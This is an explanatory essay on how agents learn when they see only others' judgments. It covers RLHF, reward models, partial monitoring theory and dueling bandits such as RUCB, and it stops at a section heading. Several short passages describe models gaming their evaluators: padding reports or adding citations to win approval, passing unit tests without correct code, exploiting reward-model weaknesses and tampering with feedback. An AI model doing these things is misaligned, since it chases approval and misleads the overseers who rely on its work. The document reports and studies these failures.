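# Acting well when the only evidence of success is others' judgments

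## What does it mean to know one's success only through others' judgments?

People and machines often have to act without ever seeing whether their actions worked, and get only someone else's opinion of the result. Students, consultants and job applicants all face some version of this problem, which has become central in artificial intelligence because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots) partly on people's opinions of the models' answers.

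Suppose a company asks an AI research assistant how Japan's market for elderly consumers will develop up to 2050. The assistant writes two reports. One estimates total demand and tests how much the estimate changes under different assumptions about income and spending. The other divides older people into groups, such as those who live alone and may need care at home and active retirees who may want to travel, and covers the business opportunities in each. A manager reads both and picks the second. Nobody later checks which report was right, and nobody could check the long-range figures until 2050. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, describes this pair of reports; the manager is hypothetical.

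The assistant is the *agent*, meaning whatever chooses the actions, whether a learning algorithm, a language model or a person. The manager is the *evaluator*, the person or model whose judgments reach the agent. The *outcome* is what happened as a result of the action, such as whether the forecast held up and how the company fared by relying on it. *True utility* is how good that outcome is by the standard the agent ought to serve. Here that standard is presumably the company's interest in a sound decision, although someone has to settle even that. The manager's pick is a *comparison*, a judgment that one of two results is better, without any score.

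*Regret* is the total loss from not having played the best available action from the start. If the best style of report would have been worth 10 units to the company on each of 100 occasions, and the assistant's reports were worth 7 on average, its regret is 300. Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, give the general formula. In round t the agent takes an action I_t, the environment settles an outcome J_t, and the agent suffers a loss L(I_t, J_t). After T rounds the regret is

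R_T = max over i of Σ [L(I_t, J_t) − L(i, J_t)],

where i runs over the single actions the agent could have stuck to throughout. In their setting the agent receives a feedback symbol each round and never sees J_t or the loss. It therefore cannot work out its own regret. An observer who knew everything could, and that observer's figure is the one theorists use to grade the agent.

Some real training data closely resemble the manager's pick. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts to compare pairs of anonymised research reports on more than 5,000 questions. The experts chose one report from each pair, without giving scores, and could not declare a tie. They also wrote a sentence or so of explanation, which the researchers kept for auditing and did not train on. The guidelines suggested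 spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judgments had some factual basis, since a filtering stage had already removed reports with evident errors and the experts checked whether citations supported the claims beside them. But the procedure included no follow-up on what happened to anyone who relied on a report.

### Outcomes, ratings and comparisons

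Sometimes an agent can observe the outcome directly instead of relying on others' judgments. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both, along with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. In these domains a program can compute the *reward*, the number that a learning algorithm tries to raise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Checks differ in how closely they match the outcome. Winning is all there is to success in chess, but unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and *The Hitchhiker's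 Guide* warns that a model may find code that passes them without being correct.

A rating is a number from an evaluator, such as four out of five. It indicates how good the evaluator thinks the work is, so from a long run of ones the agent could infer that all its work is poor. A comparison indicates only which work the evaluator prefers, so the manager could pick one report over the other whether both are excellent or both are useless. Wu and colleagues stress that a preference alone does not establish that either report meets essential requirements, which is why their benchmark combines 776 criteria for marking reports one at a time with 323 guidelines for comparing them.

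Even so, people who collect feedback mostly ask for comparisons, mainly because comparisons are more consistent. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) observes that different people, or one person in different moods, may rate the same answer differently. Two raters who use a scale differently can still agree on which answer is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and each choice took three to five seconds on average. They also ran a test without human inconsistency, in which a program supplied either exact scores or error-free comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.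 Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games, so the advantage seems to depend on the task.

Comparing attempts is also easier for the evaluator than demonstrating the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but had no reward function for them. They made 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Lambert makes the same point about text in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, where he notes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't yet write it themselves. Some requests, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, have no right answer to check. People may even supply comparisons without meaning to, as when a search engine learns from which result they click.

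The evaluator can also be a large language model (LLM), called an *LLM judge*. The term goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which prompted a model either to compare two answers or to grade one from 1 to 10. Developers now use such judges to assess finished models, provide feedback during training and build datasets, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). People usually check a judge by comparing its judgments with human ones. The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built on the model GPT-5.5 matched human readers on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. That figure measures agreement, not whether the readers had picked the report that would serve them better.

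The case for comparisons looks weaker with LLM judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the same models still picked winners, and on many questions with hardly any gap the winner changed between runs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed LLM judges more when they compared answers than when they scored them, even though the prompts told them to assess only whether the answer followed instructions. Newer judges may well be steadier, but a forced choice can still produce a winner when there is no real difference between the answers.

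### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to turn comparisons into behaviour. Developers of language models usually first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. RLHF proper then takes three steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

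Developers first collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, an evaluator picks one, and this happens many thousands of times.

They then fit a *reward model*, a learned score that predicts which result evaluators will prefer. This needs an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952. If A and B have utilities uA and uB, then

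P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

If two answers have equal utilities, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. Fitting works backwards from choices to utilities, so if evaluators chose A over B in 73 of 100 cases, the gap that best explains their choices is about 1. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. It can then score answers that nobody has compared.

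The formula depends only on the gap between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point or show the absolute level of utility. The estimated size of a gap depends on how consistently evaluators choose the same option, so careless mistakes can distort it. The formula predicts that a rater facing an enormous gap will almost never choose wrongly, but real raters make mistakes at some steady rate however easy the case. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%.

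Another, larger assumption is that a person has one stable utility for each answer. Lambert doubts this in *The Nature of Preferences*, because people's preferences drift, possibly while they label a single batch, and depend on how the screen displays the options.

In the last step, the developers train the model against the reward model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of the starting model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and the model being trained may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

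This arrangement is attractive because it requires little human judgment. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. It helped to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changed. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

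### Judgments as evidence and judgments as the goal

An agent may treat a judgment as evidence about true utility, or it may try to maximise approval itself. These approaches lead to different behaviour once the agent knows something about the evaluator. Suppose the assistant notices that the manager tends to pick whichever report has more citations, relevant or not (a habit that Lv and colleagues warned their experts against). An agent that maximises approval will add citations, whereas one that treats the picks as evidence will give them less weight, because they are less informative about quality than it had thought.

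Some early systems treated approval itself as the goal. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes one in which a trainer sent the agent +0.5 or −0.5 and the algorithm used those numbers as its reward. It learned useful behaviour while the trainer was consistent and did worse when the trainer was not. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead proposed that even a hand-written reward function is an observation about what the engineer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the engineer had in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends this to many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations and remarks in ordinary language, by modelling each as a roughly rational choice from which the agent can infer the underlying reward.

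De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, holds that natural agents treat reward as evidence of value, and compares this to sight. A signal from the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the signal. Likewise, on this view, the reward signal from eating something updates an estimate of its value. A rigged signal is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. But agents learn the true value only if the signals are not systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent that fails to learn it because its true interest is healthy eating but its signal is sugar. Treating judgments as evidence does not help an agent that is wrong about how those judgments come about.

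RLHF mixes the two attitudes. It first treats people's comparisons as evidence about a hidden utility and fits a reward model to them. It then trains the policy to maximize that model's score, and only the penalty for moving away from the original policy allows for the score being wrong.

### Three ways to fail

The judgments may carry too little information. If the two market reports differed only in an assumed growth rate, and the manager could not tell which rate was sounder, the manager would make the same picks whichever rate was right. The agent could not learn which rate was right from those picks, however many it saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which deals with evaluators who see only part of what happened, states the general point that when several accounts of what the evaluator wants fit the same feedback, no learning algorithm can single out the true one without further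 assumptions.

Judgments can also provide plenty of information about the wrong thing. If a manager reliably prefers confident prose to careful prose, the agent will accurately learn the wrong standard, and more data from the same manager will only teach it that standard more precisely. Agreement among several evaluators offers limited protection, because they may share the same preference, and researchers often do not report even the level of agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Lv and colleagues checked their raters more carefully, pausing any expert who fell below 80% accuracy on a set of test pairs. But the researchers had decided the correct answers to those pairs by discussion, so the test compared the experts' judgments with the researchers'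 own.

The judgments may also track utility well only until an agent trains on them. When authors know nothing of the manager's tastes, the length of a report may be a fair sign of thorough research. An assistant trained on the manager's picks can learn to write long reports without doing the research, and the manager's preference for length then rewards padding. An audit of the manager's picks among reports written before the training would have missed this problem, because the manager's judgment of those reports was sound. An agent might also influence how people train or update the reward function, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls *feedback tampering*.

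## When can an agent learn to act well without ever seeing its losses?

*Partial monitoring* is the general theory of learning when the feedback an agent sees differs from the loss it suffers. It deals with the problem that judgments can carry too little information, and for games with finitely many actions and outcomes it gives the exact conditions under which they carry enough for the agent to learn to act well.

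A partial monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action the agent can take and a column for every outcome that can occur. The *loss matrix* L gives the loss for each combination. The *feedback matrix* Φ gives the symbol that the agent sees, such as "approved" or "rejected". The agent knows both tables from the start. In each round it chooses an action and sees the resulting symbol, but not the outcome or the loss.

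Theorists usually assume only that the sequence of outcomes was fixed in advance, so it cannot react to the agent. They judge an algorithm by its expected regret on the worst possible sequence. The lowest worst-case expected regret that any algorithm can achieve is the game's *minimax regret*, and most of the theory concerns how fast it grows with the number of rounds T. If it grows more slowly than T, the agent can learn to act well, in the sense that its average loss approaches that of the best single action.

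### Approval that carries no information

Suppose the research assistant from the earlier example has a manager who cannot judge growth rates. The assistant writes one report on each of many markets and must assume either high or low growth in each. The company loses 1 unit if the assumption is wrong and nothing if it is right. The manager approves every report.

| | Growth is high | Growth is low |
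|---|---|---|
| Assume high | loss 0, "approved" | loss 1, "approved" |
| Assume low | loss 1, "approved" | loss 0, "approved" |

Suppose growth is high in every market in one world and low in every market in another. The assistant gets the same feedback in both worlds, so its actions have the same probabilities in both. Let N be the expected number of times it assumes high growth in T rounds. In the high-growth world, the best fixed action loses nothing, so the assistant's expected regret equals its expected loss, T − N. In the low-growth world, its expected regret is N. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

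Over 1,000 reports, then, every possible assistant receives 1,000 approvals but has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin for each report achieves this minimum, with an expected regret of exactly 500 in both. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2017) uses the same pair of matrices as its example of a hopeless problem.

### Paying for an audit

Suppose the assistant can also hand a market to a specialist, who always gets the growth rate right and tells the assistant what it was. Each handoff adds a loss of c, measured in the same units as the loss from a wrong report.

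| | Growth is high | Growth is low |
|---|---|---|
| Assume high | loss 0, "approved" | loss 1, "approved" |
| Assume low | loss 1, "approved" | loss 0, "approved" |
| Audit | loss c, "it was high" | loss c, "it was low" |

Let p be the share of markets in which growth is high. An agent that always assumes high growth loses 1 − p per market on average, one that always assumes low growth loses p, and one that always audits loses c. The better of the two guesses never loses more than 1/2 on average, so auditing can beat both only if c is below 1/2.

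If c = 0, an audit is never worse than a guess, so an assistant that always audits has no regret and nothing to learn.

Suppose c is 1/4. Auditing is then the best action when p lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and one of the guesses is best outside that range. The assistant has most trouble when p is near an edge of the range. Say p differs from 3/4 by a small amount ε. To choose between auditing and assuming high growth, the assistant has to find out which side of 3/4 p is on. This takes about 1/ε² audits, roughly the number of tosses needed to tell apart two coins whose biases differ by ε. Each audit adds at most ε to the regret, so together they add only about 1/ε. If the assistant never finds out, its regret could be as high as εT. The worst case for the assistant is when these two amounts are equal, which happens when ε is 1/√T, and the regret is then about √T. Over a million markets that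 is on the order of 1,000.

When c is above 1/2, an audit is never the best action, whatever p is, yet only audits provide information. Let c be 1 and let p be either 0.51 or 0.49. Finding out which takes around 10,000 audits, and each adds about half a unit more loss than a guess, for a total of about 5,000. Guessing at random for a million markets instead would add 10,000 more loss than always making the better guess. A larger gap between the two values of p would take fewer audits to detect, and a smaller one would matter less, so this is close to the worst case. In general, over T markets, the worst gap ε is about T^(−1/3), and the regret grows as T^(2/3).

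The book gives this argument for c above 1/2, under the name "matching pennies with costly feedback". It notes that the argument fails for c at or below 1/2 and leaves that case to the reader. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the answer for a spam filter that may reply "don't know" at cost c. Regret is zero at c = 0, grows as √T (up to logarithmic factors) for 0 < c ≤ 1/2, and as T^(2/3) for c above 1/2.

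### Which losses the feedback can reveal

To choose between two actions, an agent needs only the difference between their losses. Actions a and b are *globally observable* if there is a function v, which attaches a number to each action and feedback symbol, such that for every outcome i

L(a, i) − L(b, i) = Σ v(k, Φ(k, i)),

where the sum runs over all actions k. In words, if the agent could play every action against the same outcome and add up the numbers attached to the symbols it saw, it would get the exact loss difference. It can play only one action per round, but it can estimate the sum by varying its choices over many rounds.

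In the audit game, the loss of "assume high" minus the loss of "assume low" is −1 when growth is high and 1 when it is low. The formula holds if v is −1 for the specialist's "it was high", 1 for "it was low" and 0 for every approval. Without the audit, no choice of v can work, because the manager approves whether growth is high or low. The right-hand side is therefore the same in both cases, while the left-hand side changes sign.

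*Local observability* is a stricter condition. Each action is best in some region of outcome frequencies, and two actions are *neighbours* if their regions share a border. For neighbours a and b, local observability allows v to use feedback only from a, b and any action that ties with them along the whole border. The agent can then compare a and b by playing actions that are nearly as good as either. A game is locally observable if every pair of neighbours is locally observable, and globally observable if every pair is globally observable.

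With c = 1/4, the region where auditing is best lies between the regions where each guess is best, so the two guesses are not neighbours. "Assume high" and "audit" are neighbours, and their loss difference is −1/4 when growth is high and 3/4 when it is low. The audit's feedback is enough to determine this difference, so the game is locally observable. With c = 1, the guesses are neighbours, meeting at p = 1/2, and neither gives any information, so the condition fails. At c = 1/2, the audit ties with both guesses at the point where they meet, so v may use the audit's feedback.

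An agent can meet these conditions without ever finding out how well it is doing. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a game with two actions and four outcomes in which one action is always better by 1 unit. The feedback shows which one, but not whether the losses were 0 and 1 or 1 and 2. Comparisons are similar, since they don't fix the zero point of utility. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) classify a linear version of the dueling bandit as locally observable. In this game, the agent picks two options and sees only the difference between them.

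### Four classes of game

The *classification theorem* covers every game with finitely many actions and outcomes.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | At a million rounds | Audit game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | one action is always best | 0 | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | locally observable | about √T | 1,000 | 0 < c ≤ 1/2 |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | c > 1/2 |
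| Hopeless | not globally observable | proportional to T | 500,000 | no audit available |

The figures for easy and hard games leave out constants, which depend on the game and can be large. To halve its average regret per round, an agent needs about four times as many rounds in an easy game and eight times as many in a hard one, while in a hopeless game no number of rounds is enough.

No finite game has a rate between these, such as T^0.6, and the audit game shows roughly why. When two actions are nearly tied, with a gap of ε, the agent needs about 1/ε² informative observations to separate them. Each observation adds about ε to the agent's regret if the informative actions are nearly tied for best, and some fixed amount if they are not. If no action is informative, the agent cannot separate the two at all.

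In easy games, minimax regret grows as √T. It grows at the same rate when the agent sees the loss of every action after each round, and in a *bandit* problem, where the agent sees only the loss of the action it took. Hiding the losses in easy games therefore need not increase regret by more than a constant factor and perhaps a logarithmic one.

Changing only the definition of the loss can also change a game's class. In one pricing game, a seller names a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts. In *Bandit Algorithms*, the loss depends on the revenue from the sale, which the seller can work out, so ordinary bandit methods apply. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) instead defines the loss as the extra money the buyer would have paid, or a fixed amount when there is no sale. The seller then can't compare distant prices by trying only those prices, and the game is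 hard.

The theorem took nearly two decades to prove in full. Rustichini began the subject in 1999 with a weaker kind of regret. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved, for ordinary regret, that every finite game either has linear regret or allows a regret of about T^(3/4). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the T^(3/4) bound to T^(2/3) in 2006 and found a game in which nothing lower is possible, but nobody knew which games allowed √T.

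*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) classifies almost all games with two outcomes, using a criterion that one can check by eye. In these games, an action reveals either the outcome or nothing. The criterion uses a list of the actions that can be best, ordered by their loss under one outcome. If two adjacent actions in the list both reveal nothing, the game is hard or hopeless, and otherwise it is easy. At c = 1/4 the list is "assume high", "audit", "assume low", so the audit is between the two guesses. At c = 1 the audit drops out of the list and the guesses become adjacent. The theorem does not cover c = 1/2, where the audit can tie for best but is never the only best action.

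Bartók and colleagues extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes. Their result was complete for outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but for arbitrary sequences they too had to leave out games with actions that can only tie for best. Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap in 2018 and saw no reason to expect such games to be rare in practice. They also found that earlier proofs had wrongly swapped an expectation and a maximum, and gave a new algorithm that avoids the problem.

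Minimax regret is pessimistic. If growth were high in 90% of markets, a few dozen audits would usually be enough to show which guess was better, even at c = 1. Bartók and colleagues prove that when outcomes come from a fixed distribution, regret in a locally observable game grows only logarithmically with T, at a rate that depends on how far apart the actions are. The limit to finitely many outcomes also matters, because Lattimore's *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) shows that with infinitely many outcomes, every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game. Di Gennaro and colleagues recover √T and T^(2/3) for infinitely many outcomes by requiring losses and feedback to be linear.

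### Estimating losses that the agent never sees

Most algorithms for these games use the function v to estimate loss differences. In the audit game, suppose the assistant audits each round with probability 0.1. When it audits and hears "it was high", it records −1/0.1 = −10 as its estimate of the loss of "assume high" minus the loss of "assume low". When it does not audit, it records 0. If growth is high, the average record is 0.1 × (−10) = −1, which is the true difference. Dividing by the probability of auditing makes up for the rounds in which the assistant learned nothing.

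The assistant adds up these records over the rounds and turns the totals into probabilities. An action's probability falls exponentially as its estimated total loss rises. This favours actions that seem good without ruling out the others on little evidence.

Such estimates are right on average but noisy, and the noise grows as audits become rarer. If the assistant audits with probability 0.1, it occasionally records a 10. With probability 0.001, it would rarely record a 1,000. It therefore has to adjust its probabilities to explore where the estimates are weak. When c is above 1/2, it can do this by auditing a fixed share of rounds at random. If it audits 1% of a million rounds, the loss from auditing and the accumulated noise in the estimates are both around 10,000. Fewer audits would increase the noise and more would increase the loss from auditing, so this simple scheme already reaches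 the T^(2/3) rate.

In easy games, exploring a fixed share of the time is too wasteful, and the algorithm has to choose more carefully. In *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) have it solve a small optimisation problem each round to find the probabilities and estimation function that minimise the sum of extra loss and noise. They illustrate the idea with the audit game at c = 1/4. Suppose the totals give probability 0.5 to assuming high growth, 0.4 to assuming low growth and 0.1 to auditing. Splitting 0.8 of the probability evenly between the two opposite guesses loses 1/2 on average whatever happens, whereas an audit loses only 1/4. Moving that 0.8 to the audit therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.2, and the algorithm also learns more. In this game the optimisation never leaves positive probability on both guesses, so an assistant that is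 unsure which way to guess drops one of the guesses and audits more.

### Apple tasting and model routing

A grower can sell an apple or bite into it. Biting reveals whether the apple is rotten but makes it unsaleable, and selling it reveals nothing. This problem, known as *apple tasting*, is an easy game by the criterion of Antos and colleagues, because one of the two actions reveals the outcome. A game with only two actions is never hard, because there is no third, inferior action that the agent must take to get information. Mannor and Shimkin describe a similar problem in *On-line Learning with Imperfect Monitoring*, in which a doctor faces two diseases and has a treatment for each. The doctor can see whether the second treatment worked but not whether the first did, so a doctor who prescribes only the first learns nothing about which disease is common.

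Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, find the same structure in services that run two language models, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. For each question, the service either serves the weak model's answer or queries the strong model. A query incurs a loss of 1, and serving a wrong answer from the weak model incurs a larger loss, say 2.5. The service finds out whether the weak model was right only if it queries the strong model and compares their answers. With these losses, it should query whenever the weak model's chance of error is above 40%. Near that threshold, the expected loss from querying is hardly higher than from serving the weak answer.

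Questions differ, so the service also needs to use what it knows about each one, which theorists call the *context*. Earlier algorithms for games with context either solved an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, or assumed that outcomes depend on the context in a simple, roughly linear way. Balagopalan and colleagues allow any prediction model that can learn from past contexts, actions and feedback symbols. In each round the model estimates the probability of each outcome, and the algorithm uses those probabilities to compute the expected loss of each action. It then explores by one of two rules.

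For games that are only globally observable, the algorithm usually plays the action that looks best and spreads a small fixed probability evenly over all of them. For locally observable games it gives every other action the probability

1/(k + κ × gap),

where k is the number of actions, the gap is how much worse the action looks than the best one, and κ sets how strongly the gap counts. The best-looking action gets the rest. With two actions and κ = 20, an action that looks worse by 0.1 gets a probability of 25%, and one that looks worse by 0.9 gets 5%. Researchers already used this rule for bandits, and it turns out to work here unchanged. The two rules achieve regret of order T^(2/3) and √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the game and on how hard the outcomes are to predict.

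The researchers tested the second rule on 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the weak model and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the strong one. They varied the penalty for an error from 1.8 to 3.3. Their method had a lower average total loss than an earlier algorithm based on confidence intervals, with both a linear prediction model and decision trees. A cruder method that explores for a while and then commits to what it has learned was also competitive, despite its worse guarantee.

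The test is limited as evidence about agents that cannot see their losses, for two reasons. The researchers state that they chose each method's settings after looking at the total losses, which a deployed router could not do. They also counted the strong model as correct by definition, so a question that both models got wrong counted as a success, and no amount of querying could have revealed the error.

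### A fairer standard for hopeless games

In a hopeless game every algorithm has linear regret, so ordinary regret hardly distinguishes a sensible agent from a reckless one. Rustichini's version compares the agent with the best result that the feedback permits. Take the outcome frequencies x that actually occurred, and consider every set of frequencies y that would have produced the same feedback for every action. The benchmark, as Lattimore writes it, is

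V*(x) = min over π of max over y of L(π, y),

where π is a mixture of actions. It is the lowest loss per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew everything the feedback could ever tell it.

When the manager approves everything, the assistant can't tell one set of outcome frequencies from another. If it always makes the same assumption, such as high growth, it could be wrong on every one of 1,000 reports. If it tosses a coin each time, it makes about 500 mistakes. That error rate of 1/2 is the best it can guarantee, so tossing a coin has no regret by this standard.

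The benchmark is more useful when feedback gives only partial information. Mannor and Shimkin consider a computer that sends data over one of three network links, only one of which works at any moment. After each attempt it gets a one-bit hint, which is always "a" when link 1 was working and always "b" when link 3 was. When link 2 was working, the hint is "a" or "b" with equal probability. If "a" arrives half the time, link 2 may have been working throughout, or links 1 and 3 may each have worked half the time. The hints don't distinguish these cases, so the computer can guarantee only that a third of its data gets through, which it could achieve without hints by picking links at random. If "a" arrives only 10% of the time, however, link 3 must have been working at least 80% of the time, so always using link 3 guarantees that at least 80% of the data gets through.

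Lattimore reports that in every finite game the minimax Rustichini regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), and shows that in some games it grows as T^(4/7), or about 2,700 at a million rounds. An agent can therefore always learn to do as well as its feedback permits, but in the approval game it will still be wrong half the time.

### Knowing what the feedback means

All these results assume that the agent knows both tables. Mannor and Shimkin call this knowledge essential, because without it the agent could not draw meaningful inferences from the signals.

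The audit game was easy when the assistant could read the form, but it becomes hard if the assistant doesn't know what the entries mean. Suppose the specialist reports the growth rate as a 1 or a 0, and the assistant does not know which means high. If it sees only 1s, growth may be high everywhere with 1 meaning high, or low everywhere with 1 meaning low. The feedback is the same in both worlds, but the best guesses are opposite. By the same reasoning as before, the regret in one of the worlds is at least T times the smaller of c and 1/2. At c = 1/4, that is at least 250 over 1,000 rounds. The theorem leads to the same conclusion if we treat the meaning of the digits as part of the hidden outcome, because the enlarged game is not globally observable.

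The loss and feedback tables also have to stay the same. Balagopalan and colleagues leave for future work the case in which losses and feedback depend on the context, although they point out that trusting a weak model's wrong answer is worse for some questions than for others. Human evaluators' feedback also depends on what they see and believe, and the agent has no table describing how. RLHF instead assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the feedback, and uses it in place of Φ. Comparisons can test parts of that assumption, such as whether people's choices are consistent with each other, but they cannot show that the utility behind those choices is the one the agent ought to serve.

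## How much can be learned from comparisons alone?

A search engine can record which results people click, but not whether those results were relevant. Click counts are a poor measure of relevance because people tend to click on results near the top of the page whatever their quality. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, proposed using clicks only to compare ranking methods. The engine merges the results of two methods into a single list, and the method whose results get more clicks wins. The goal is to find the best method through these comparisons while showing users as few bad results as possible.

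In a *dueling bandit* problem, then, the agent picks two options in each round and learns only which one won. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a fixed list of K options. A *preference matrix* describes such a problem completely. For three ranking methods it might look like this, where each entry is the probability that the method on the left beats the method at the top:

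| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent does not know these numbers. A is the best option in the sense that it beats each of the others more than half the time. Such an option is called the *Condorcet winner*. Some matrices have none because preferences can be circular, but we assume for now that one exists.

Users see results from both methods, so the usual definition of regret counts both. An option's gap is the probability that A beats it minus 1/2, here 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, and a round's regret is the average of the two options' gaps. A duel between B and C adds 0.2, and one between A and B adds 0.05. Only a duel of A against itself adds nothing, but it also gives no information, so the agent has to stop learning to stop adding regret. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent keeps observing the best option's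 reward for as long as it plays that option.

*Weak regret* counts only the shortfall of the better of the two options, so comparing A with any challenger adds no regret. This suits an evaluator who uses only the better of two results, like the manager with two market reports. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) defines both kinds of regret in units of utility instead of winning margins.

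### How RUCB finds the winner

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound*, or RUCB, is an algorithm from Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. It gives each option the benefit of the doubt until the evidence rules it out. For every pair it keeps an optimistic estimate of the chance that i beats j:

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j)/n + √(α ln t / n),

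where n is the number of duels between the two, t is the number of rounds so far, and α sets how cautious the algorithm is. The researchers used α = 0.51 in their experiments.

Suppose A and B are the only options, and A has won 12 of their 20 duels. B's winning rate is 0.40. The second term is √(0.51 × 3.0/20), or about 0.28, so the optimistic estimate for B is 0.68. This is above 0.5, so B could still be the better option. After 2,000 duels at the same rate, the second term is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.44, which rules B out.

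Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm lists every option whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against each of the others. These are the possible champions, and it picks one. If only one option is left on the list, it becomes the presumed best. As long as that option stays on the list, the algorithm picks it at least half the time.
2. It looks for the opponent with the best optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion's chance against itself counts as exactly 1/2.
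3. The two options duel, and the algorithm records the result.

After 20 duels, B's estimate of 0.68 is above 1/2, so the agent compares A with B again. After 2,000 duels, the estimate is below 1/2, so A's strongest opponent is A itself, and the agent shows only A's results. B's estimate then rises slowly because ln t keeps growing, and B gets another duel whenever its estimate reaches 1/2.

If B kept winning exactly 40% of the time, it would first drop out after about 290 duels. It would take part in about 700 duels in a million rounds and about 1,060 in a billion. Each duel adds 0.05 to the regret, so the total would be about 35 after a million rounds and 53 after a billion.

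Zoghi and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1/2, regret stays with high probability below a constant plus

Σ 2α(Δ_j + 4Δ_max)/Δ_j² × ln T,

where the sum runs over the options other than the best, Δ_j is the gap of option j, and Δ_max is the largest gap. The part that grows with time has one term per option, although the number of pairs grows as K². With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs, but the agent only has to see the other 63 lose to the best one.

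The size of the constant also matters. With α = 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the whole bound for the example is about 2,000 at a million rounds, compared with 50,000 for an agent that never stopped dueling A against B. But at α = 0.51, the constant in the proof exceeds 10 to the power of 180, so the theorem does little to explain RUCB's good experimental results at that setting. On problems with 16, 32 and 64 search rankers, RUCB ended with less than half the regret of the next best algorithm.

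RUCB assumes that the preference probabilities never change and that some option beats all the others. Zoghi and colleagues checked the second assumption on subsets of their 64 rankers. For every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets had a ranker that beat all the others.

### Exploring first and committing afterwards

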